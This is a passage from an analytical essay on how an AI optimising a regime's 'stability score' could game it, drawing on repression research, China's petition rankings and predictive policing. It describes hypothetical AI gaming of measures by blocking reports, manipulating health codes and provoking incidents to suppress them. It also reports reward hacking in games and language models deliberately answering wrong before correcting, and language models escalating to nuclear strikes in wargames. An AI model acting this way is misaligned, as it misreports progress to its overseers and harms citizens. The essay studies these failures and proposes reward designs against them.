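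In work published in 2018, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found the opposite in Vietnam, where American bombing increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgents. The American military used a computer to combine the answers to 169 questions into a security grade for each South Vietnamese hamlet, and planners used the grades when they chose targets for air strikes. The computer rounded the scores, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades and different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the rounding points. This is a close precedent for an AI with a stability score, although it concerns bombing by a foreign army in a war, and arrests in peacetime may work differently.

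Some of these results may differ because they measured the effects of repression at different times. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov (2019) followed eight decades of political behaviour in Ukrainian communities that had suffered to different degrees in Stalin's famine of 1932–34, which killed over three million people. The harder-hit communities behaved more loyally towards Moscow as long as Moscow could credibly punish opposition. When that threat receded, they showed more opposition than other places. Anyone who evaluated the repression while the threat was credible would have concluded that it worked and found no backlash.

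In a 2023 study of local governments in China, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led to larger purchases of facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They tested this partly by comparing how places responded to weather that usually favours protest. Because they measured incidents, the same measure discussed here, they could not tell whether the people who stayed at home had become more content or only more careful.

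The most extreme recent case is Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that AI street cameras, installed to enforce the dress code for women, did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. It is not known how much that violence added to the risk of a later uprising, and the Ukrainian evidence suggests that it could take decades to find out.

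None of these studies gives a backlash figure that a ministry could use for its own capital. In Lyall's villages the short-run figure would have been negative. This evidence suggests that b varies widely between places and over time, and that a government's early results are biased towards showing no backlash.

### The security agent's incentives

In 2019, Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski published a formal model of preventive repression that focuses on the people who carry it out. In the model, a ruler depends on a security agent whose effort prevents opponents from organising and so raises the ruler's chance of staying in power. The ruler cannot fully control the agent, who can also use the position to gain influence at the ruler's expense ("politics") or to collect rents that do not reduce the ruler's own income ("corruption").

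Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler and a security chief are both better off when politics is the chief's only temptation than when the chief can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler is also more likely to survive. This is surprising because one might expect a ruler to prefer a corrupt security chief to an ambitious one.

An AI could appeal to a ruler because it would seem to want neither influence nor bribes. But Dragu and Przeworski's model assumes that more preventive effort makes the ruler safer, so the only problem it considers is how to get enough of it. If backlash rises steeply once repression passes some point, a lazy or distracted security service may have been unintentionally keeping the regime below that point. Replacing it with a system that carries out every arrest its calculations support would remove that limit. This inference combines their model with the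 argument about backlash and does not appear in the model itself.

### Zero-covid and the blank-paper protests

China's "zero covid" policy, which measured infections and aimed for none, is a partial real-world case of pushing a measure to its limit. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials rigidly enforcing lockdowns and other controls for nearly three years. In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests then broke out in several cities.

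Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which displayed no forbidden words and made the protests harder for the authorities to suppress without serious consequences. Some crowds made political demands as well as protesting lockdown rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the surveillance system was tuned to identify individuals and worked poorly against a mass of people who shared the same frustration. The government detained or pressured some participants, even as it dropped many of the controls that December.

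The timing is consistent with a threshold in public tolerance. Controls that most people had put up with in 2020 were provoking street protests by the end of 2022, and the earlier years of compliance would have given an AI little warning. But some of the failure came from outside the policy, because the omicron variant spread so easily that the same restrictions achieved less. The target had also been set by people rather than by an AI.

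The Party's survival is also awkward for the argument. The policy did not fail by the definition of G used here, though it produced the most open political dissent in China for many years. The government got out of the crisis partly by giving the protesters much of what they wanted. The AI in the worked case could only wait or make arrests. Suppose it could also grant the crowd's demand, at a cost of 50, and that this would remove the risk without any backlash. Conceding would then beat both waiting (100) and making arrests (220). An AI that ignores backlash would still choose arrests, because it puts their cost at 20.

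### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises between states provide some evidence on whether current AI systems would make concessions. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, one language model played all eight invented nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and each had an escalation score between −2 and 60. The experiment tested five models, now long outdated, in three scenarios with ten runs each.

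All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without conflict. Every model also built up its armed forces, although the simulation rewarded disarmament with gains in "political stability". In one run GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack as a way to "neutralize" a rival's new nuclear weapons, a crude version of the pre-emption calculation. Such actions made up no more than about 0.2 per cent of the total in the four models with safety training. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and warned that the results might depend on the wording of the prompts.

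Escalation scores depend on how the model is prompted and configured. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the conflict-free scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, cut it by 48 per cent. That last result suggests that some of the measured escalation was noise, because the scale runs from −2 to 60 and a model that picks actions at random will score as aggressive.

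Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, and some escalation remained under every treatment. They also acknowledge that the experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their other objectives. This is the important question for a survival objective, because an instruction to de-escalate may conflict with what the score rewards.

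The tendency to escalate also varies by model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) calls the results of crisis simulations mixed and cites a wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, its own tests covered seven models and 400 scenarios, and Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Some of the games used a scenario called "Regime Survival". Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which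 made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it lost every time, but it was restrained enough that a test without a deadline would have made it look safe. In games with a deadline it won 75 per cent, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In one Regime Survival game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited". A random accident built into the game turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

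However, the game's rules favour escalation. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, so a model that concedes usually loses territory. In every game about a rising power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, but they had been told that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The models' refusal to concede is still odd, since some were losing anyway and could have tried a symbolic concession.

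Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used less loaded material. In four crisis exercises, they gave six current models the same briefings and options as students in American university programmes. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent and every model chose significantly more severe actions. The students' choices became more severe too, so the scenarios probably account for part of the rise.

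The models mostly explained these choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An official who read only the explanations could easily miss that the actions were getting harsher. This matters because an AI is more likely to advise on the use of force than to order it. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that people tend to defer to computer-generated recommendations, and may do so more readily if they mistake a system's imitation of deliberation for the real thing.

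These experiments transfer poorly to domestic repression. A rival state can strike back within a turn, which gives a model an immediate reason for restraint, while a crowd usually cannot, and backlash from mass arrests may take years to appear. That would make pre-emption more attractive at home than abroad. But a government can also calm its own citizens in ways that wouldn't work on a foreign enemy, such as paying the wages they are owed, and a model might well do so if given the option. Safety training could also lead a model to refuse to plan arrests even if it would agree to play a general in a war game.

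The closest thing to a domestic version is the "Rebellion" scenario in the social simulator *YuLan-OneSim* (2025). Citizens weigh their grievances and decide whether to rebel, while a government agent chooses how to repress them. The stated aim is to study how different strategies affect social stability. A useful test here would add concessions to the government's options, delay the backlash, and score the agent on incidents while separately recording whether the regime survives. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

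## Suppressing reports instead of grievances

An AI can lower a stability score without mass arrests by interfering with the steps that turn a grievance into a report. Fewer reports then reach the capital, while people have as many grievances as before. This is causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that, unlike regressional and extremal failures, it can occur without any uncertainty or misunderstanding, because the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. In one of their examples, a regulator uses a wind-speed model to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. Better data would not fix the failure in an AI whose orders mention only the score, because the AI could suppress reports while knowing that the grievances remained.

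### Where an intervention breaks the chain

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, which fall at different points on the chain from grievance to score.

A regulator can act on a shared cause of the goal and the measure. In the example province, this means resolving grievances, which produce the reports and, by assumption, the danger to the regime. Reports and danger both fall, which is presumably what the minister wanted, but the score also becomes less informative. If officials settled nearly every dispute over land and wages, most of the remaining reports might be miscounted football crowds, and most of the remaining danger might come from the garrison. Lowering the score further would then do little to reduce the danger.

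A regulator can also act on an intermediary, a variable that lies between the goal and the measure. In the province, the intermediaries are the share of grievances that become incidents (p) and the share of incidents that officials report (r). Police can lower p by stopping people from gathering, and clerks can lower r by turning complainants away, without resolving any grievances.

In the last case, metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure directly, for instance by deleting petitions from the register.

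The province started with 1,000 grievances, 100 incidents and a score of 90. If officials resolve 300 grievances, the score is 700 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 63. If they resolve none but cut the reporting rate from 90 to 20 per cent, the score is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20, although 100 incidents still take place. To reach 20 by resolving grievances alone, they would have to settle 778 of them by returning land, paying wages and punishing police officers, which is much harder than turning people away at a counter.

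Among provinces that nobody has pressured, one with 20 reports is probably calmer than one with 90. An AI could learn this correctly from old records and still go wrong when it forces the number down. Gao and colleagues give a causal version of their answer-length example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so the scores alone would not identify the cause. To identify it in the province, somebody would have to count grievances without relying on the reporting offices.

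### Five years of blocked reports

Unresolved grievances carry over from one year to the next. Suppose 1,000 new grievances arise each year, none fades by itself, and one in ten open grievances leads to an incident each year. One group of officials resolves 30 per cent of all open grievances each year and reports incidents honestly. Another group resolves none and reports only 20 per cent of incidents.

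| Year | Open grievances, officials resolving 30% | Score | Open grievances, officials blocking reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 63 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,190 | 107 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,533 | 138 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 4 | 1,773 | 160 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 1,941 | 175 | 5,000 | 100 |

The officials who block reports have the better score every year, although by year five they have more than twice as many open grievances. To hold the score at 20, they would need to cut the reporting rate each year, down to 4 per cent in year five. If a new governor then restored honest reporting, the score would jump to 450 although nothing in the province had changed, and the governor would probably get the blame.

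In reality some people die, move away or give up, which would slow the growth. Others get angrier the longer they wait.

### China's petition rankings

China's petition system (*xinfang*, or "letters and visits") shows how officials respond to a target of this kind. The law scholar Carl Minzner described it at a roundtable published as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010). Government and Party offices at county level and above received about 11.5 million petitions in 2003, roughly twice the number of court cases. Minzner cited a Chinese study which found that officials addressed fewer than 0.2 per cent of individual petitions.

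The leadership also used the petitions to judge local officials. Minzner explained that if 400 petitioners came from Sichuan in six months, Beijing might infer that officials there were less competent than those in Gansu. That inference was reasonable as long as local officials did not control who reached Beijing.

*The Rise of the Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2014) dates the pressure on local officials to the early 1990s. After the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, the Party changed its evaluation standards to make officials more sensitive to protest. It already had evidence that targets could distort reporting. Surveys in the late 1980s had found that many local police, who faced high quotas for solving cases, failed to report crimes.

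In 2005 the central authorities began to rank regions by their petitioners. According to Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013), they recorded where petitioners in Beijing came from and punished regions that had many. Provinces also had their own rules. In Anhui, Minzner said, local officials received a warning if a group of 50 petitioned in the provincial capital or 20 in Beijing, and a suspension if the numbers reached 100 or 30 respectively. As he described them, these thresholds applied whether or not the complaint was justified.

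Local governments responded by intercepting petitioners. Sara Davis, who interviewed 34 people for Human Rights Watch in 2005, told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China about "retrievers", plainclothes police or hired men whom provinces sent to Beijing to seize petitioners and take them home. One elderly woman said that retrievers recognised her and her husband's accent in the street and that a crowd of them beat the couple. By 2009 provinces were also using "black jails", unlawful detention sites that were often rooms attached to the provinces' own hotels in the capital. In April of that year the foreign ministry was still denying that these jails existed, but in November a magazine tied to the government described them in detail.

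Li Xiaorong, a researcher who had investigated the jails, told the same roundtable that the official figures left out petitioners retrievers had caught before they could register. Interception therefore lowered the reporting rate, much as blocking reports does in the province. It also created new grievances. One woman Davis interviewed had gone to the police after her husband and two neighbours raped her. A court sentenced her to a year in prison for false accusations, and guards there shackled her for days at a time. As soon as she got out, she went back to Beijing to petition, now with a complaint against the state as well.

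The ranking stopped in 2013. The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* relayed a report that the national petition office had received orders to stop compiling it after the new leadership took over in March. Caixin still described the abolition as a plan in November, so the ranking may have formally ended some time after the last monthly list.

By then at least one city was reviving the idea. The Party secretary of Hefei, Anhui's capital, proposed ranking counties and districts monthly from June. Leaders of the two worst places would be called in for "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk, and could lose their posts after three months at the top of the list. Yao Wenhui, a newspaper columnist, complained in an article translated by the human rights group Dui Hua that superiors had come to judge officials by how many petitioners they "resolve",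 not how many problems. Yao also thought that officials would go on intercepting people without any ranking, because petitions expose their own misconduct. If so, the ranking made an existing habit worse, and abolishing it would not end the interceptions. Central authorities have since issued guidelines promising to stop officials from obstructing lawful petitions, but China Digital Times carried a report that local officials often prevented people from taking cases to higher authorities.

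Petitions have since moved largely online, and officials are still judged on them. In *Mechanical Responsiveness*, Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) studied one district of a large Chinese city between 2020 and 2024. The district grades its officials on indicators such as response rate, repeat petitions and public satisfaction. It completed 91 per cent of cases a year, though this usually meant only that officials had told the petitioner the outcome. Of 861 published cases, officials resolved 31.2 per cent, acted on another 37.8 per cent without necessarily resolving them, and only replied to the rest. Residents who petitioned to remove chemical plants that emitted toxic gas received a reply about a suspended housing project.

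Even 31.2 per cent probably overstates the district's performance, because the district publishes only cases that are not sensitive, and about 100 of the 269 resolved cases were requests for information, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn. The satisfaction ratings were more informative than the completion rate. They averaged 92 per cent for resolved cases and 31 per cent for those that got only a reply, though fewer than half of the cases had a rating. The number of people taking complaints to higher authorities also rose after the district introduced a petition app, despite the higher response rate.

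### How strict targets can produce unrest

Minzner mainly argues that strict targets produce the unrest they are supposed to prevent. In 2006, after the provincial high court denied them back wages, 70 migrant workers in Anhui surrounded the provincial Party headquarters. The next day, Party leaders arranged compensation on terms that technically violated the ruling. An official whose career depends on preventing crowds has good reason to buy off any that form. People with a grievance then learn that threatening a mass petition may work where a lawsuit has failed. Minzner also cites research on courts in southern China that used their own budgets to pay petitioners to leave the streets.

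Under such targets, p rises because officials reward protest by buying off some protesters, and N rises because they use violence against the others and leave the original problems unsolved. The score may not show either increase. At a reporting rate of 20 per cent, incidents in the province could rise from 100 to 449 and the score would still be below its earlier level of 90.

It is unclear how much of China's unrest this explains. Minzner acknowledged that concessions like the one in Anhui were rare, and protest could also have grown because local governments were seizing more land. Large protests have been uncommon under Xi Jinping even though officials still have to answer for petitions, so enough coercion can apparently contain the effect, at least for some years.

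Weng'an county in Guizhou was one case in which it did not. In June 2008, over 10,000 people attacked the Party and government building and the police station, as openDemocracy reported. The death of a teenage girl, which the police had ruled a drowning, triggered the attack. The province's Party secretary blamed long-neglected disputes over mining, demolition and resettlement. His explanation fits the argument about accumulating grievances, but it also conveniently put the fault on the county's officials.

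### The Henan health codes

Retrievers had to find petitioners one by one, but during the pandemic officials had a health-code database that could stop someone from travelling at all. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out in June to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, many found that their health codes had turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the clearest instance of political manipulation of the codes and write that local officials reportedly changed them remotely. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later punished five officials and put the number of depositors affected at 1,317.

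A red code acts between the grievance and the incident, so it lowers p, but the depositors still did not have their money. Hundreds of them protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and the next day the authorities announced the first repayments. The red codes had delayed a large protest by about a month and caused a national scandal. They had also made red codes a less reliable sign of infection risk, because the depositors' codes did not reflect one.

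Humans made this decision, but an AI ordered to minimise incidents, with access to such a database, could do the same to any number of people at almost no cost. It would not need hotel rooms or hired men, and people stopped at home would not form a crowd that anyone could photograph.

### When silencing protest makes a regime safer

A protest can endanger a regime directly, not only signal danger as the argument so far assumes. It shows other discontented people that they are not alone and gives them something to join. An AI that prevents protests would then make the regime safer even if it never resolved a grievance, and fewer incidents would be real progress towards the ruler's goal.

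The best-known evidence that Chinese censors act on this theory comes from Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. For a 2013 study, they collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of the government and its leaders often stayed up. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together in the streets, even when the posts supported the government. In a 2014 follow-up, the researchers submitted their own posts and found the same pattern. This suggests that the censors were lowering p while leaving up much of the criticism, which leaders could use to learn which officials were unpopular.

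The studies show what censors regarded as dangerous. They don't show that deleting the posts prevented an uprising, and censorship has tightened since.

However, there is a good theoretical reason to think it could. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have done so. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, another two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the police remove only the person who needed one other, only one person riots. The remaining 99 people are as angry as before, but the danger really has fallen. It would return in full if a newcomer willing to go second joined the crowd.

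Hu and colleagues see something similar in online petitions, which they think absorb potential protest and give people time to cool off. They also expect empty replies to build up resentment in the long run. Both can be true, as in the example of the province. Suppose, using invented weights, that each open grievance adds 1 to the danger facing the regime and each incident adds 20, because of the people it might draw in. The danger at the start is then 1,000 + (100 × 20) = 3,000.

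| Policy | Score, year 1 | Danger, year 1 | Score, year 4 | Danger, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve 30% of open grievances each year | 63 | 2,100 | 160 | 5,319 |
| Prevent protest (p falls to 2%) | 18 | 1,400 | 72 | 5,600 |
| Block reports (r falls to 20%) | 20 | 3,000 | 80 | 12,000 |

For the first three years, preventing protest leaves the regime in less danger than resolving grievances does, so the objection holds and the score ranks the two policies correctly. In year four, the backlog of grievances outweighs the benefit of preventing protest, but preventing protest still scores much better than resolving grievances. Blocking reports never reduces the danger. It scores almost the same as preventing protest, but the danger in the first year is more than twice as high because the incidents still take place and other people still see them.

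A count of incidents therefore tracks the goal only while most of the danger comes from people joining in, the backlog of grievances stays small, and officials report a constant share of incidents. King, Pan and Roberts described a government that could keep the backlog small by acting on the criticism of officials that it let people write. An AI that also suppressed this criticism, because complaints counted against its score, would lose that source of information.

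Preventing small protests also protects a regime less when news of an event reaches everybody at once. After the Ürümqi fire in 2022, people in many cities already knew, without seeing a local protest, that others shared their anger about the lockdowns.

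## Provoking incidents in order to suppress them

An AI that earns credit for every threat it neutralizes can raise its score by starting incidents and then stopping them. It would have no reason to start any if it were scored on how few incidents occur. A ministry that wants to keep the regime stable could easily write either objective without noticing the difference.

Suppose 100 incidents begin in the example province each year and the police contain 80 of them before they spread. An AI that directs the police provokes 40 more. It contains 38 of these, or 95 per cent, because it knows in advance when and where they will happen.

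| Measure | No provocation | 40 provoked incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 140 |
| Incidents that escape control | 20 | 22 |
| Threats neutralized | 80 | 118 |
| Share of incidents neutralized | 80% | 84% |
| Fall in incidents next year, if provocation stops | 0% | 29% |

The counts of incidents and escapes get worse, as they should, but the other three measures improve. The share neutralized rises because easy incidents make up more of the total. The last row matters because officials often set targets as an improvement on the previous year, so a bad base year makes the next year look better.

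China's petition rankings counted petitioners, and the documented response was to intercept them rather than recruit more, which fits the table. But even with a plain count, an AI that planned far ahead might provoke a riot if the riot gave the government an excuse for arrests that kept the count low for years.

### The cobra effect

This failure takes its name from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to claim it, and there were soon more cobras than before. The evidence is better for Hanoi in 1902, where the French administration paid for rat tails. The historian Michael Vann found reports of live rats running around without tails and of people raising rats for the bounty.

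Manheim and Garrabrant treat the cobra effect as a kind of adversarial Goodhart. The regulator uses an incentive to add its own measure to whatever the agent already wanted:

new goal of the agent = old goal of the agent + M.

The agent then finds a cause of M that the regulator had left out because it never varied. In the province, this cause is the number of incidents that the security service starts itself. The number stayed at zero while nobody gained from starting incidents, so the old records contain no evidence of what happens to the score when the number rises.

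A police chief who is paid a bonus for suppressing incidents might still refuse to provoke them, because he also cares about his reputation and perhaps has a conscience. An AI trained only on a stability score may have no such reason to refuse.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent only selects from existing cases. A chief who gets a bonus for each arrest could arrest the people on the risk list who are easiest to find. This would make the errors in the list more harmful but wouldn't add any threats.

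### What a provoked incident is worth

Suppose the AI gains 1 point for each incident it suppresses and loses 5 for each one that escapes. If it suppresses 95 per cent of the incidents it provokes, each is worth on average

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70.

The AI suppresses only 80 per cent of the incidents that arise by themselves in the province, so each is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20 points on average. It therefore loses points on these incidents and can make them up by provoking others. The 40 provoked incidents in the table raise its yearly score from −20 to +8. Provoking a thousand would raise the score to +680, while the number of incidents it fails to suppress would rise from 20 to 70.

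A larger penalty for escapes helps only if it keeps up with the AI's ability. At a success rate of q, provocation no longer raises the AI's expected score once the penalty exceeds q / (1 − q), which is 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Penalties this large would also give the AI a strong reason to crush ordinary protests or prevent an escape from being recorded.

It works better to drop both payments, charge the AI 1 point when any incident begins, and return the point when the incident ends. An incident that the AI provokes and suppresses now earns nothing, and one that escapes leaves the charge in place:

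0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05.

Provocation now loses points at any success rate below 100 per cent. The AI still has a reason to deal with incidents that other people start, because doing so regains the lost point.

### Potential-based reward shaping

The charge and refund are an example of a general result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When the real goal is rare or distant, engineers often add smaller rewards for progress towards it, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Their answer was rewards of the form

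F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. The potential, Φ, is a number attached to each state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

With no discounting (γ = 1), a path from state s₀ through s₁ and on to sₙ earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. Any route that ends where it began earns zero, however many times the AI goes round it. In the province, Φ is 0 when all is calm and −1 while an incident is open, so starting one costs 1 and ending it returns 1. The bonus for neutralizing threats does not have this form. It pays for the journey from incident to calm and charges nothing for the journey from calm to incident, so every lap adds a point.

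Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may make an inferior policy look best. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

The theorem preserves the incentives of the original reward even when that reward is a bad one. If the ministry kept its +1 and −5 and added the charge and refund on top, a provoked incident would still be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 6 = +0.65, so the +1 bonus has to be removed. With the charge and refund alone, provocation is worth exactly zero if escaped incidents eventually burn out and the charge is returned, so a ministry would probably want to keep a separate penalty for escapes. The scheme also requires someone to record the start of each incident.

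### Informers, quotas and stings

Police forces have faced this incentive for more than a century. Yevno Azev began selling information about Russian revolutionaries to the tsarist police in 1893. In 1903, while the police were still paying him, he became head of the Combat Organization, which carried out assassinations for the Socialist Revolutionary Party. Under him, it killed Vyacheslav Plehve, the interior minister whose ministry ran the police, in 1904 and the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei, in 1905. The police valued Azev for his access to plots, which he would have lost if the party had stopped plotting.

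Azev also betrayed many of his comrades, and historians disagree about whether he mainly served the police, the revolution or himself. After a revolutionary journalist exposed him in 1908, the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, told parliament that Azev was an informer and not a provocateur, on the grounds that a provocateur initiates crimes himself. In 1911 another police informer, Dmitry Bogrov, fatally shot Stolypin in a Kiev theatre. Bogrov had got his ticket from the police by warning them of a plot he had invented.

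Arrest quotas can lead officials to invent threats. NKVD Order 00447, which the Soviet secret police issued in July 1937, gave each region a quota of "anti-Soviet elements" to arrest, with totals of about 76,000 people to execute and 193,000 to imprison. Regional chiefs needed permission to exceed their quotas, and many asked for it. By November 1938, about 767,000 people had been sentenced under the order and 387,000 of them executed, five times the original quota. Interrogators tortured prisoners into confessions, which supplied the names for further arrests. Chiefs who fell short were in danger themselves but faced no penalty for false confessions, so they had no need to provoke a real conspiracy. Stalin approved many of the increases, however, so the terror was not simply a case of officials exploiting a careless ruler.

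In a 1974 article, the sociologist Gary Marx collected 34 publicly known cases of informers and undercover agents in American protest movements. He judged that in about two-thirds of them the agent had gone beyond gathering information to active provocation. The sample can't show how common provocation was, because agents who only listened were less likely to become publicly known. The cases still illustrate the incentive, since an informer who earns money or avoids prosecution by supplying evidence of danger has a reason to provoke a group that turns out to be harmless.

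American terrorism stings are harder to classify. Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School reported in 2014 that nearly half of the more than 500 federal terrorism convictions since 2001 had come from cases involving informers. In one case, an informer offered James Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, $250,000 to join a plot to bomb synagogues. The trial judge said the government had come up with the crime and provided the means, but the jury rejected his entrapment defence, and she sentenced him to 25 years.

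Defenders of stings reply that a man willing to plant what he believes is a bomb might have found a real accomplice later. They may be right in some cases. Nobody can observe what Cromitie would have done if the informer had never approached him, and his conviction counts as one threat neutralized whether or not he would have attempted an attack.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Recorded threats can rise without anybody provoking them, because police find more trouble where they look for it, and a system that learns from their findings will send them back to the same places. In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, on drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, PredPol repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far away from the estimated pattern of drug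 use. These neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. When the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, the system eventually sends the officer only to B. When the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits between the districts depends on luck and the initial records.

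They also ran the model on the Oakland data. The district with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of the police when compared with the runner-up, and 61.0 per cent when compared with a district chosen at random, but in both cases it ended up with 100 per cent.

The loop weakens when residents' reports also count. If reports and police discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the top district about 60 per cent in the first comparison and 66 per cent in the second. Both figures are wrong, but neither amounts to a runaway loop. This result assumes that residents report crime accurately everywhere, so it would not hold in a province where clerks turn complainants away.

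As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that if police spend 90 per cent of their days in A and 10 per cent in B, the system should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. In the simulations, the split of police days then settled near the right figures.

The correction can help an analyst tell such a loop from provocation. It removes the surplus of threats that exists only because of where the patrols went, but not the incidents that the AI caused. Those incidents should also show up in sources that don't depend on the police, such as hospital admissions.

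An AI could also provoke incidents without planning to. Suppose that sending riot police to a peaceful gathering sometimes sets off a scuffle, and that each scuffle ends in arrests that add a point to the AI's score. A system that learns by trial and error would start sending riot police to more gatherings, which would cause more scuffles.

### AI systems that earn rewards for solving problems

The clearest machine examples come from games and involve prolonging a problem more than creating one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one account, a 2019 project trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that when the agents had the chance to destroy enemy units that could regrow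 their shields, they let the shields recover and then damaged them again. If the agents had lost a point for every shield point the enemy regained, this cycle would have earned them no net reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe similar behaviour in two games. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The dungeon game NetHack is so hard that almost no agent wins, so developers train agents on the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Regime survival is also too rare a signal to train on, so the designers of a stability AI would probably add similar intermediate rewards.

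A language model can come closer to provocation because it can itself make the mistake it later fixes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer a question twice, with a bonus for progress between the two answers. *PAG* (2025) uses a bonus of α times the change in accuracy, so a model loses points for changing a right answer to a wrong one, but the bonus does not penalize starting with a wrong answer.

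Suppose each right answer earns 1, and correcting a wrong answer earns a further α. Two right answers then earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If α is greater than 1, a model that can reliably find the right answer does best by getting it wrong the first time. Giving α for a right first answer as well would add the missing penalty for a wrong one, because two right answers would then earn 2 + α.

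A related pattern has appeared without any such bonus. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that models trained only for accuracy increasingly dropped a correct answer and then recovered it. A reward that depends only on the final answer is the same whether or not the model does this. Their own reward would remove any gain from a deliberately wrong first answer. It gives 1 point for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, plus a smaller amount for judging objections correctly. The final-answer point doubles if both the first answer and the objection to it were wrong. A model that deliberately answers wrong first can therefore earn at most 2 points from its answers, the same as a model that is right both times, and it risks not recovering.

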